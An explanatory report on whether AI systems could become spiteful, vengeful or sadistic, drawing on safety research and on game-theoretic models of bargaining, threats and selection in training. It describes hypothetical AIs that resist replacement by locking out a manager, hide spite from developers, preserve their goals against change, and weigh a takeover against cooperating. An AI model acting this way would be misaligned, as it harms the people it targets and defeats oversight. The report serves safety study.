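# Spite, vengefulness and punitiveness as possible motives of AI systems

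## What are spite, vengefulness and punitiveness, and who suggested that an AI might have them?

Spite, vengefulness and punitiveness are hostile dispositions towards others. Psychologists and biologists have studied them in people and animals for decades. Since about 2020, a small group of researchers has asked whether an AI could acquire them too, and what would follow if a very powerful one did. Their worry differs from the more familiar one that an AI would harm people because they are in the way of some other goal.

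Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, an AI system does the purchasing for a manufacturer, and a manager, Anna, plans to replace it with a competitor's product. The system locks Anna out of her accounts and carries on buying parts. It would have ignored her if she had worked in another department. In the second, Anna has already left the company and can no longer affect the system's work. The system has this information, but it still spends part of its budget on sending false complaints about her to her new employer. It gives up money it could have used, and all it gets in return is that Anna is worse off.

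Philosophers call a goal intrinsic when an agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental when the agent wants it as a means to something else. Locking Anna out was instrumental. The complaints look intrinsic, though a system might also pursue an enemy who has left in order to impress the remaining managers, which would make the complaints instrumental.

Most writing on dangerous AI is about instrumental harm, meaning harm done as a means to some other goal. Its central argument, the power-seeking frame, is that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, so a capable system with almost any such goal has a reason to gather power and disempower the people who might stop it. The argument doesn't depend on the system's attitude to people, and in its usual form the system is indifferent to them. A spiteful agent, by contrast, has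 an other-regarding preference, meaning a preference about how others fare that it holds for its own sake, and it wants them to fare badly.

### Four motives and one kind of behaviour

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate what other agents want. CLR's later work builds on this definition. A purchasing system would qualify if it outbid a rival, at a loss, for parts it had no use for, simply because the rival wanted them. A system that became spiteful only when someone crossed it would also qualify, since the motive need only be present under some conditions. This breadth matters for how plausible the idea is, because a general wish to do great harm to everybody is rare in humans, as Macé and colleagues note, while the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing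 is widespread.

Vengefulness, or retributivism, is spite towards those who the agent believes have wronged it or broken a norm. The purchasing system is vengeful if it sets out to harm Anna because she once tried to replace it. An agent can be vengeful even if its belief is false or the wrong did not hurt it. Group-directed spite targets others because they belong to a group, whatever they have done individually. For example, the system might pay every supplier from one region late and accept the penalty fees.

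Taylor (2024), in *Measurement Research Agenda*, lists spite and vengefulness as preferences, but punitiveness as a tendency to carry out or recommend disproportionately large punishments of wrongdoers. Suppose a supplier delivers one day late and the purchasing system advises cancelling every contract, suing, and warning the whole industry against the supplier. That advice is punitive whatever the reason for it. The system may want the supplier to suffer, may have absorbed a harsh company manual, or may overestimate how well severity deters. Conversely, a vengeful system that never gets the chance to punish anyone will show no punitiveness. Taylor warns that researchers must also separate punitiveness from norm enforcement and deterrence, which people generally want. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, gives punitiveness as its example of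 a trait that can help cooperation in one setting and contribute to conflict in another.

Under Taylor's behavioural test, an AI system has a preference for some consequence if, across a wide range of situations, including ones unlike its training, it chooses the actions that it believes will make that consequence more likely. The test doesn't require feelings, so an AI could be spiteful without being angry. It also helps distinguish intrinsic preferences from instrumental ones, because a system can be expected to stop pursuing a mere means in situations where it no longer serves the end. However, Taylor is not sure that goals are the right way to describe very powerful AI systems.

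Sadism is an intrinsic preference that others suffer. If a sadistic purchasing system had two equally effective ways of ending a supplier's contract, it would pay extra for the one that causes the owner more distress. Psychologists have looked for sadism in people by testing whether they will make an effort to hurt others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* reports an experiment by Buckels and colleagues in which participants could blast an innocent opponent with white noise. Among those who scored high on some "dark" personality trait, only the sadists turned the noise up once they realised that the opponent would not fight back. They were also the only ones to put in extra time and effort for the chance to blast the opponent.

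*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (2024), by the independent researcher Jim Buhler, distinguishes spite from sadism by comparing them to two kinds of utilitarianism. Utilitarians hold that people should bring about as much good as possible. Preference utilitarians measure that good by satisfied wishes, while hedonistic utilitarians measure it by pleasure and pain. Buhler suggests that spite and sadism differ in a similar way. A spiteful agent cares whether the victim's wish goes unfulfilled, while a sadist cares how much the victim hurts. For example, a man acts out of spite if he promises his dying brother to keep the family farm together and then, after his brother's death, sells it in parcels purely to defy him, even though his brother can no longer feel anything.

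Buhler lists several signs of sadism without spite. The sadist hurts people who consent to it and does not mind that no wish of theirs is violated. He inflicts physical rather than psychological pain, and he wants to witness the suffering, or at least to be certain of it. He also leaves alone anything he believes has preferences but no feelings; Buhler's examples are Alexa, ChatGPT and plants. An AI that believes its rivals cannot suffer therefore has no sadistic reason to attack them, but it could still have a spiteful one.

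In people, spite and sadism usually occur together. Buhler concedes that people rarely violate another person's wish without caring about the reaction, and therefore reads "intrinsically" in the 2023 definition loosely, so that someone who thwarts others because it makes them suffer counts as both spiteful and sadistic. The distinction is still useful in practice. Buhler thinks some spite may be worth having because it stops others from systematically bullying the agent, so a developer might want to remove an AI's sadism without removing whatever makes it hard to bully.

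### Putting a number on spite

A simple formula captures generalized spite. Let an agent's utility, u, be

u = own payoff − λ × other's payoff,

where λ, the spite weight, is the value that the agent places on one unit of the other's loss relative to one unit of its own gain. At λ = 0 the agent is selfish in the ordinary sense and indifferent to the other. A negative λ would make it altruistic.

Suppose the purchasing system and a rival system both want a scarce batch of parts. If they settle and share the batch, each gets 6 units of value. If they fight a bidding war, the purchasing system gets 4 and the rival gets 1.

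| Choice | Own payoff | Rival's payoff | u if λ = 0 | u if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Bidding war | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |

The indifferent system settles, but the system with λ = 0.5 goes to war, even though war cuts its own payoff by a third and the total from 12 units to 5. In general, an agent will accept a loss c to inflict a loss d whenever λ is greater than c/d. Here the agent loses 2 and its rival loses 5, so it chooses war once λ exceeds 0.4. An agent can therefore care about itself more than twice as much as it cares about hurting its rival and still reject the settlement, provided that war harms it much less than it harms the rival. At λ = 1 the agent cares only about the difference between the two payoffs, like a player in a strictly competitive game.

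A single fixed λ is too crude for the other motives. A vengeful agent has a λ of zero towards most others and a positive λ towards those it blames. In group-directed spite, λ depends on who the other is. For sadism, the payoff term has to represent how the other feels instead of what the other wants. Punitiveness has no specific λ, since it is a pattern of conduct that many utility functions could produce.

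### Where an AI's motives would come from

A modern AI system's dispositions are by-products of its training, and nobody sets its value of λ directly. Language models, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and AI agents, are trained in stages.

In pretraining, an algorithm shows the model a huge amount of text and adjusts its parameters to make it better at predicting what comes next. To predict well, the model has to learn a lot about whatever produced the text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned how to multiply. Learning to predict text also teaches the model to imitate characters, because so much of what people write is the speech and actions of particular individuals. Researchers call such a character a persona. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research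 Agenda* (2026) loosely defines personas as collections of correlated propensities, meaning traits that tend to occur together in the training text. A model that takes on some of these traits is therefore likely to show the rest.

Developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it on sample conversations. Next, in learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Sometimes several AI systems act in the same environment, and one system's score can depend on what the others do. The persona agenda treats the finished assistant as roughly a recombination of characters the model had already learned. According to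 a footnote, this is more likely to hold for training on instructions than for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Macé and colleagues suggest that an AI system might become spiteful because spite makes its threats more credible or directly raises its score against rivals, because it picks up spite from the people it learns from, or because a harmless lesson generalizes badly.

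### How the idea developed

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a British charity that works on s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. CLR once defined that scale as vastly more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. A reader pointed out that this might include a future in which humanity settled many planets and lived on each about as it does now. CLR, which was already reconsidering the wording, changed the definition to suffering that is significant relative to how much one should expect the future to contain.

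The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began with conflict rather than spite. Its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), covers how powerful AI systems might bargain, threaten and make commitments, and how they might cause a disaster by mistake in the process. Such a disaster would not require malice, because a system can carry out a terrible threat just to keep a commitment. In announcing the agenda, CLR named malevolence, accident and conflict as possible sources of s-risks, chose to focus on conflict, and placed work on hatred and sadism outside the agenda's scope. One commenter on the announcement agreed with that emphasis, arguing that an amoral AI would have little reason to prefer that humans suffer rather than not exist, and that there was not "much reason to expect an immoral AI system".

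Within months, Althaus and Baumann (2020) took up malevolence, chiefly as a human problem, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They examined what might happen if people with highly psychopathic, narcissistic or sadistic personalities, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, gained control of advanced technology. A short passage suggests that artificial agents might also show behaviour resembling malevolence if it proved useful during training. Althaus and Baumann infer that psychopathy and sadism brought advantages in at least some circumstances, because these traits evolved in some humans. The inference is weak as it stands, since a rare trait can also persist as a by-product of others, and they also doubted how far the notion of malevolence makes sense outside humans. But the passage already contains the central idea of the later work, that training could reward hostility much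 as evolution may have done.

In a March 2021 research update, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed causes of conflict between intelligent agents. Most of them, such as uncertainty about the other side's resolve or the inability of either side to make binding promises, could lead to conflict even between systems that serve their owners faithfully. The last cause could instead arise from a failure of alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. An agent might have no interest in finding a deal, or might even have an intrinsic motive to harm others. The update drew on evolutionary accounts of aggression, spite and retribution, but left open how an AI could acquire the kind of wish to harm that would lead to vast suffering.

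In a 2023 post, Macé and colleagues gave definitions, candidate mechanisms and some proposed remedies, mostly changes to training data and scoring. They were not confident that anyone could reduce spite in an AI whose goals had already gone wrong, and they argued for further work partly because some remedies might take few resources. Taylor's agenda, which CLR published in June 2024, turned from theory to measurement. It proposed tests on existing language models, though Taylor had considerable doubt that the results would carry over to far more powerful ones. The agenda treated spite as one of several properties conducive to conflict, which Taylor calls "s-risk conducive properties". The others include dangerous capabilities, the lack of helpful capabilities such as spotting a deal that suits both sides, and a preference for risk.

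Until its 2026 persona agenda, CLR was concerned with spite mainly because it could start or worsen a conflict. The agenda adds motives for creating suffering outside any conflict, and so gives more weight to spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. CLR also moved from evaluating these traits to understanding how they emerge in language models and how developers might steer them. The change followed experiments, some with CLR's participation, in which narrow additional training made models broadly malicious.

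One small organisation and people close to it did nearly all of this work. Taylor and Buhler both build on the 2023 post, which appeared on a web forum rather than in a journal. Elsewhere, spite is usually one item in a longer list. The Cooperative AI Foundation includes spite and vengefulness among the propensities it wants researchers to define and measure, and Forethought's *Project Ideas* lists the absence of spiteful preferences among the dispositions that might help AI systems get along with others of comparable power.

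## Why might a spiteful AI be worse than an indifferent one?

Suppose an AI system escapes human control and ends up with most of the world's resources. An indifferent system may kill everyone while taking what it needs, but it gains nothing from harming people once they are out of its way. A spiteful system could still gain from hurting people who are already helpless. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) would rather have a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, be indifferent to people than malicious. CLR thinks a powerful AI with malicious traits could bring about something significantly worse than the destruction of all value, which would leave nothing good in the universe but also nobody suffering.

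Macé and colleagues describe two ways spite could lead to catastrophe. It can make an agent more willing to enter a destructive conflict when it could have settled, and it can make harming others a goal in itself, even without a dispute. The conflict route matters to people only if at least one of the AIs involved cares enough about what people want, because otherwise people have lost whether or not the AIs fight. Harm as a goal matters to people even if none of the AIs cares what they want.

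### How spite narrows the room for a deal

The standard model of destructive conflict comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states with rational leaders go to war, given that war destroys things both sides value. He imagined two people who can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it, each paying $20 for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better under any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range, and it exists because fighting costs money.

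The states in Fearon's model care only about their own share. The calculation below, made for this report, adds the spite weight λ. The purchasing system from the earlier examples (agent 1) and its rival (agent 2) are dividing a supply of parts worth 1. If they fight, agent 1 wins the whole supply with probability p, and otherwise agent 2 wins it. Fighting costs them c₁ and c₂ respectively, so agent 1 expects p − c₁ and agent 2 expects 1 − p − c₂.

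A deal that gives agent 1 the share x is worth x − λ₁(1 − x) to it. Fighting is worth (p − c₁) − λ₁(1 − p − c₂). Agent 1 accepts the deal if it is worth at least as much as fighting, which rearranges to

x ≥ p − (c₁ − λ₁c₂) / (1 + λ₁).

The same steps for agent 2, whose share is 1 − x, give

1 − x ≥ 1 − p − (c₂ − λ₂c₁) / (1 + λ₂).

The right-hand sides are the least that each agent will accept. Subtracting both from 1 leaves the width of the bargaining range:

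width = (c₁ − λ₁c₂) / (1 + λ₁) + (c₂ − λ₂c₁) / (1 + λ₂) = (c₁ + c₂)(1 − λ₁λ₂) / ((1 + λ₁)(1 + λ₂)).

Without spite, the width is c₁ + c₂, as in Fearon's model. The table uses even odds and a cost of 0.10 to each side.

| λ₁ | λ₂ | Least agent 1 accepts | Most agent 2 concedes | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.467 | 0.600 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.067 |
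| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

Macé and colleagues say that spite lowers the subjective cost of conflict and raises the reward of winning, and both effects appear in the formula. The term λ₁c₂ is agent 1's satisfaction at the damage to its rival, which offsets part of its own cost. The divisor is 1 + λ₁ because agent 1 values each extra unit of the supply for having it and also, with weight λ₁, for its rival not having it.

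Even so, a deal exists in most of these cases. The range closes only when λ₁λ₂ reaches 1, for example when both agents value the other's loss as highly as their own gain. In this model, one very spiteful agent facing an indifferent one can always find a deal, though it may demand more than its odds of winning would justify. It makes such a demand when λ₁ is greater than c₁/c₂, because agent 1 then enjoys the rival's losses from war more than it minds its own. Fearon's assumption that war is a net cost to each side no longer holds for such an agent.

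### Why a narrower range can mean more fighting

If both agents knew everything relevant about each other, they could find a deal in a narrow range as easily as in a wide one. Fearon's explanation of war therefore requires another obstacle, such as private information that each side has a reason to misrepresent. Asking a rival how hard it would fight doesn't help much, since every rival does better by claiming to be tough. He also points to the two sides' inability to commit to a deal, for instance when a concession today would make one of them stronger tomorrow.

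In one of Fearon's models, a state makes a demand without knowing the other side's cost of fighting. A larger demand gains more if the opponent concedes, but makes war more likely. Unless war would be very costly for the state, its best demand carries some risk of war.

Spite can be added to this model too. Agent 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and each agent has an even chance of winning a fight. Both agents know that agent 1's cost of fighting is 0.10. Only agent 2 knows its own cost, and agent 1 considers every value from 0 to 0.20 equally likely. The next table, also calculated for this text, shows agent 1's best demand and the resulting chance of a fight.

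| Who has a spite weight of 0.5 | Agent 1's demand | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.55 | 25% |
| Agent 1 | 0.58 | 40% |
| Agent 2, and agent 1 knows it | 0.50 | 25% |
| Agent 2, and agent 1 believes it is indifferent | 0.55 | 62.5% |
| Both, and agent 1 knows it | 0.53 | 50% |

When agent 1 is spiteful, it asks for more and minds a fight less, so fights become more common. If agent 2 is the spiteful one and agent 1 knows it, agent 1 asks for less. Agent 2 then gets better terms, and the chance of a fight doesn't change. This deterrent effect is one reason to expect that training might favour spite, and it also leads to the worry that an AI without spite would be easier to exploit. Macé and colleagues note that spite does not by definition increase the expected costs of conflict.

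The danger is greatest when agent 1 mistakes a spiteful opponent for an indifferent one. It then makes its usual demand, and the chance of a fight rises from 25% to 62.5%. The exact figures depend on the invented costs, but hidden spite seems much worse than open spite, because spite can't deter an agent that doesn't know about it.

An AI's dispositions may well be hard to see. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and AI with broadly human capabilities. It argues that failures of information are especially likely there, because people find it difficult to measure an AI's capabilities and interpret its workings, and because the two sides analyse information differently. The paper is about the general causes of war, but an AI's opponents would also have to guess its spite weight. Macé and colleagues also expect that other agents will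 often lack information about what shaped an AI's preferences.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) distinguishes conflict that is bad by the AIs' own standards, which they might still fail to avoid, from conflict that is bad by human standards but not by theirs. Moderate spite makes the first kind more likely. Strong spite on both sides produces the second kind, which more intelligence or better communication wouldn't prevent because neither AI wants to avoid it.

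### Threats, alliances and safeguards

Spite can make a threat more credible. Suppose the purchasing system threatens to destroy 5 units of its rival's property, losing 1 unit itself, unless the rival hands over 4 units of value. If the rival refuses, an indifferent system has no reason to carry out the threat unless it is protecting a reputation or has committed itself in advance. A system with a spite weight above 1/5 would carry it out anyway, so the rival has good reason to believe the threat.

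The rival also has to believe that paying will keep it safe. A purchasing system that is spiteful towards everyone would still like to destroy the property after being paid, so paying doesn't protect the rival unless the system can commit to leaving the property alone. A vengeful system that counts only refusal as a wrong has a positive λ towards a rival that refuses and a λ of zero towards one that complies, so both its threat and its promise are credible. Vengefulness is therefore more useful for extortion than a general wish to do harm.

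The target may also be spiteful. An indifferent target pays, because losing 4 is better than losing 5. If a target with λ = 0.5 pays, it loses 4 and counts the threatener's gain as a further loss of 2, for a total loss of 6. If it refuses, it loses 5 but counts the threatener's loss as a gain of 0.5, for a total loss of 4.5. It therefore refuses, and a threatener that understands this has less reason to make the threat. But if the threatener has already committed itself, it carries out the threat and both sides lose.

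Such commitments worry CLR even where nobody is spiteful. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done. The demands add up to 120%, which leads to conflict. Threats can make the conflict more harmful, since a threatener has reason to choose whatever its target most wants to prevent. If the target is an AI that protects people, that could be human suffering. Taylor therefore lists a tendency to make large threats as a dangerous trait separate from spite.

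DiGiovanni's agenda proposes changes to how agents bargain that would leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. In one, called simulated conflict, agents bargain as usual, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. An agent might instead give its successor a surrogate goal, which the successor cares about slightly more than the original goal. Opponents then have a reason to threaten the surrogate goal, and carrying out those threats does less damage to the agent's original goal.

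These safeguards assume that each party wants to avoid the damage of a real conflict, which may not be true of a spiteful agent. Replacing a real war with a simulated one spares agent 1 a loss of c₁ but also spares its rival a loss of c₂, so agent 1 prefers the real war if its spite weight, λ₁, is greater than c₁/c₂. If the losses are equal, λ₁ must be above 1, so a moderately spiteful agent would still prefer the simulation. If the war would hurt the rival ten times as much as agent 1, a λ₁ just over 0.1 is enough to make agent 1 prefer the real war. CLR expects advanced AIs to adopt such safeguards by default, though it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. Its main concern is hasty commitments that rule the safeguards out.

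Macé and colleagues also worry that spite could make aligned AIs less likely to join forces against misaligned ones. Suppose an alliance would be worth 1 unit to one AI and 4 to its partner. An indifferent AI would join, but a spiteful one with λ above 1/4 would stay out because it minds the partner's gain more than it values its own. It might still join if it also valued the common enemy's loss, and spite would then help hold the alliance together.

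### Could developers buy off a spiteful AI?

A 2026 proposal shows how much some plans for safe cooperation depend on an AI being indifferent rather than spiteful. It starts from the idea that many unintended AI preferences may take little to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a high score on each task and not care whether the score affects any model that people use. Developers could satisfy such preferences as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control, which would give it less to gain from rebellion. The proposal compares these preferences to human hunger, which does little harm in people who can get food honestly.

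Suppose the AI wants high scores and can get 99% of what it wants by cooperating, 100% by taking over, and nothing if a takeover fails. If it trusts the developers to keep providing the scores, it has no reason to attempt a takeover unless it thinks its chance of success is above 99%. If the same AI is also spiteful, and values the harm it could do after a takeover as much as the high scores, a successful takeover is worth twice as much to it, while cooperating is worth no more than before. It would then attempt a takeover if it thought its chance of success was above 49.5%.

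That figure leaves out the AI's dislike of what people gain from the arrangement. The scheme appeals to developers partly because a small payment could get honest work from AIs on important safety problems, but a spiteful AI would count the value of that work to people against the offer. Suppose the work earns the AI 1 unit of whatever it wants and brings people benefits worth 100. An indifferent AI accepts, but a spiteful one subtracts 100λ and refuses if λ is above 0.01. It could value its own gain almost a hundred times as much as other people's loss and still refuse. To win over an AI with λ = 0.5, developers would have to offer more than 50 units, and the preference would no longer be cheap to satisfy.

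Some hostile wishes might take few resources to satisfy, such as a wish to beat a particular opponent at a game. A vengeful AI might also deal fairly with developers it has no complaint against, but it would easily lose trust in them. The proposal already acknowledges that an AI may doubt whether developers will keep their promises. After a broken promise, a vengeful AI might stop cooperating and also accept losses to itself in order to hurt the developers.

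Spite would also worsen an acknowledged problem with the proposal. If an AI mostly seeks reward but has a small ambition for power, satisfying its wish for reward could leave the ambition driving its behaviour. The same reasoning applies to a small amount of spite. Developers who had satisfied every wish they could identify might have left only the hostile one, and the AI would be careful not to get caught acting on it because it would still care about losing its rewards. It would also have a reason to hide its spite, since developers would be unlikely to treat a wish to hurt people as harmless.

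### When harm is the goal

An AI that values harm for its own sake could seek out victims, which none of the damage described so far requires. It could do so after it has won every conflict, or without having had one. CLR added this possibility to its concerns in 2026.

Power makes spite more dangerous because a powerful agent can harm others with less loss to itself. Under the earlier rule, an agent will accept a loss c to inflict a loss d if its spite weight λ is greater than c/d. An ordinary person has to sacrifice and risk a lot to seriously hurt an enemy. An AI that controlled most of the world's resources might be able to inflict a thousand units of harm for each unit it lost, so a spite weight just above 0.001 would be enough. Spite too faint to show in the AI's behavior while it was weak could therefore lead to great harm once it was powerful.

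The same arithmetic applies to kindness. If λ were slightly negative, a very powerful AI would use a little of its wealth to improve people's welfare, because it could do them a great deal of good while giving up very little. For such an AI, the sign of λ could matter more than its size. Small departures in either direction from exact indifference, the usual assumption in the power-seeking frame, would lead to very different futures, though an AI might also ignore preferences this weak or have none about people at all.

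Another reason for concern, according to Macé and colleagues, is that preferences tend to last. An agent has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then no longer pursue the original one. A powerful AI that wanted people to suffer would therefore try to preserve that desire, whereas a bad bargaining tactic might disappear once it stopped working.

Spite in the strict sense doesn't always lead to suffering. A spiteful AI could thwart people even after their deaths by destroying everything they hoped would outlast them. It might also regard killing people as the most complete way to thwart them, and the result would then look much like a takeover by an indifferent AI. Sadism leads more directly to the outcomes CLR fears, because a sadistic AI needs living victims. A vengeful AI has particular targets and might stop once it has punished them, but people's ideas of just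 punishment are not always proportionate or finite. Macé and colleagues point out that various belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment.

An indifferent AI could also create vast suffering if it found suffering beings useful. People similarly inflict a great deal of suffering on farm animals without wishing them ill, because doing so makes meat cheaper. But an indifferent AI would have a reason to stop if it found a more efficient method that involved no suffering, whereas a sadistic AI would not.

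All of this concerns how bad the outcome would be, but a very bad outcome can deserve little attention if it is unlikely enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a good future is worth 100, an empty one 0 and one ruled by a hostile AI −900. Compared with the good future, a 10% chance that an indifferent AI takes over and leaves the universe empty is an expected loss of 10. A hostile takeover would lose 1,000, so a 1% chance of one would matter as much. A 0.1% chance would be an expected loss of only 1.

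Nobody has a reliable figure for either probability, and CLR says no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely. The value of −900 is as much a moral judgement as a forecast. People who think vast suffering is far worse than extinction will give the hostile outcome a much lower value and worry about it even if it is very unlikely. Those who think the two are about equally bad have little reason to single out spite unless training turns out to produce it fairly often.

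## Can competition during training select for spite?

How often training would produce spite depends partly on whether spite ever raises an AI's score. Biologists and economists have built models in which spite gives an advantage. These models come from evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviors spread through a population when more successful members leave more copies of themselves. The members need not be organisms, so the models also apply, at least roughly, to a training process that keeps the high-scoring versions of an AI and discards the rest.

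This literature covers two of the routes to spite that Macé and colleagues propose: spite could improve an agent's score relative to its rivals, and it could make the agent's threats more credible. Macé and colleagues also suggest that training might not correct an excessive threat because nobody ever defies it.

### Keeping only the winner

Suppose a developer runs four versions of the purchasing system in one simulated market and copies only the version with the highest score. The four are on course for 9, 8, 5 and 5 points. The runner-up gives up 1 point to sabotage the leader, which loses 3. The runner-up then wins by 7 to 6, although its own score has fallen and the group as a whole has lost 4 points. If the developer had instead kept every version that scored above 7.5, the sabotage would have eliminated the runner-up by lowering its score from 8 to 7.

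Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, analysed this kind of incentive. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can displace it. The standard theory assumes an infinite population, where one agent's choices can't affect how well the rest do on average. In a population of n agents they can. An agent gains ground if its own payoff, π₁, exceeds the average payoff of the others, so selection favours whatever raises

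π₁ − (π₂ + π₃ + … + πₙ) / (n − 1).

Each rival's payoff therefore has a weight of −1/(n − 1), so the spite weight λ is 1/(n − 1). With two agents, λ is 1, and an agent benefits from giving up 2 points to make its rival lose 3. With 100 agents, λ is 1/99, so attacking one rival is worthwhile only if the rival loses more than 99 times as many points as the attacker.

However, the weights on all the rivals still add up to 1. If an agent could make each of its 99 rivals lose 1 point by ruining a resource they all relied on, it would come out ahead as long as it lost less than 1 point itself. In a large population, an agent therefore loses by feuding with individuals but can still gain from sabotage that harms all its rivals at once.

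As n grows towards infinity, the weight on any one rival approaches zero. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, point out that the usual equation for evolution in very large populations rules out spite for this reason. They propose a version in which selection depends on local outcomes. The size of the group within which agents compete can thus matter more than the size of the population. If a developer paired off a million agents and deleted the loser of each pair, every agent would face the same incentive as in a population of two.

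*Prejudice driven spite* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. When selection is strong in the model, spite is less common in populations of 100 than in populations of 10 or 20.

This explains harmful conduct but not a spiteful motive. An agent that sabotages its rivals only to finish first can earn the same score as one that wants them to fail for its own satisfaction. Macé and colleagues worry that training could produce the spiteful agent. They also note that an AI might adopt the training objective as its own goal, and "do better than the others" is arguably already a spiteful goal.

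### Making a rival back down

Spite can also help an agent when its success depends only on its own earnings. A textbook model of two competing firms shows how. The firms make the same product at no cost and choose quantities q₁ and q₂, and the market price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1 therefore earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). Each firm knows the other's preferences and chooses the quantity that best satisfies its own, given what the other produces.

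A selfish firm maximizes its profit by producing (1 − q₂)/2, where q₂ is its rival's output, so it produces less when its rival produces more. Two selfish firms each produce 1/3 and earn 1/9, or about 0.111.

Now give firm 1 a spite weight λ. It maximises its own profit minus λ times its rival's profit, so it sees some benefit in a lower price, and its best quantity becomes

q₁ = (1 − (1 − λ)q₂) / 2.

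With λ = 1/3 and a selfish rival, firm 1 produces 0.4. The rival cuts its output to 0.3, and firm 1 earns 0.120, more than it would have earned if it had cared only about its own profit.

| λ of firm 1 | λ of firm 2 | q₁ | q₂ | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
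| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A firm with λ = 1 does even better against a selfish rival. But as such firms spread, they meet each other more often, and when they do, they produce so much that neither makes a profit. Selection therefore settles at a λ between the selfish firm's value and 1.

To find it, suppose firm 2 has λ = 1/3. Its best quantity is then 1/2 − q₁/3. Substituting this into firm 1's profit gives

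q₁(1 − q₁ − 1/2 + q₁/3) = q₁/2 − (2/3)q₁²,

which is highest at q₁ = 3/8. That is exactly what firm 1 produces if it also has λ = 1/3. With any other spite weight it would produce a different amount and earn less: a selfish firm would get 0.090 and a firm with λ = 1 would get 0.083, against 0.094. Once every firm has λ = 1/3, no other value can spread. If all firms had a lower value, a slightly more spiteful firm would do better than the rest, and if all had a higher value, a slightly less spiteful one would.

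Both firms earn less than two selfish firms would, 0.094 each instead of 0.111, but neither would gain if it alone gave up its spite. Customers benefit because the price falls from 0.333 to 0.250.

Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, solved a more general version of this game. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, write the first player's payoff as a₁(κa₂ + m − a₁), where a₁ and a₂ are the players' actions, m is a constant and κ measures how one player's action affects the other. The stable weight on the other player's payoff is κ/(2 − κ). In the quantity game, κ = −1, so the stable weight is −1/3.

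When κ is positive, the stable weight is positive too, so selection favours kindness. Suppose, for example, that the two firms sell slightly different products and choose prices instead of quantities, and that each sells more when the other raises its price. With κ = 1/2 and m = 1, each firm comes to value the other's profit at a third of its own. Prices rise from 0.667 to 0.750 and profits from 0.444 to 0.469, so here the firms gain from their preferences while their customers pay more.

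In the quantity game, a firm has reason to contract when its rival expands, so economists call the firms' actions strategic substitutes. In the price game, a firm has reason to raise its price when its rival does, which makes the actions strategic complements. Bester and Güth had already found in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (1998) that the evolution of altruism depends on this difference. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel showed in *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences* (2007) that it also helps determine whether altruism or spite evolves in a much wider class of games. Whether competition favours spite therefore depends on whether toughness makes others yield, as it does in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses.

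### Why the rival must know

The spiteful firm gains from its spite only because its rival knows about it and produces less. If the rival mistakes it for a selfish firm, the rival keeps producing 1/3. The spiteful firm then produces 0.389 and earns 0.108, less than the 0.111 it would earn if it were selfish. Macé and colleagues note, citing Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), that selection in these models doesn't favour other-regarding preferences that nobody can observe. Possajennikov, in the working paper *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, also finds that only selfish preferences are stable under incomplete information.

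Hidden spite would still win under relative scoring. The unsuspecting rival earns only 0.093, so the spiteful firm finishes ahead despite having lost money. To tell whether an environment favours spite, a developer would have to know both what the agents can see of each other and how the environment ranks them.

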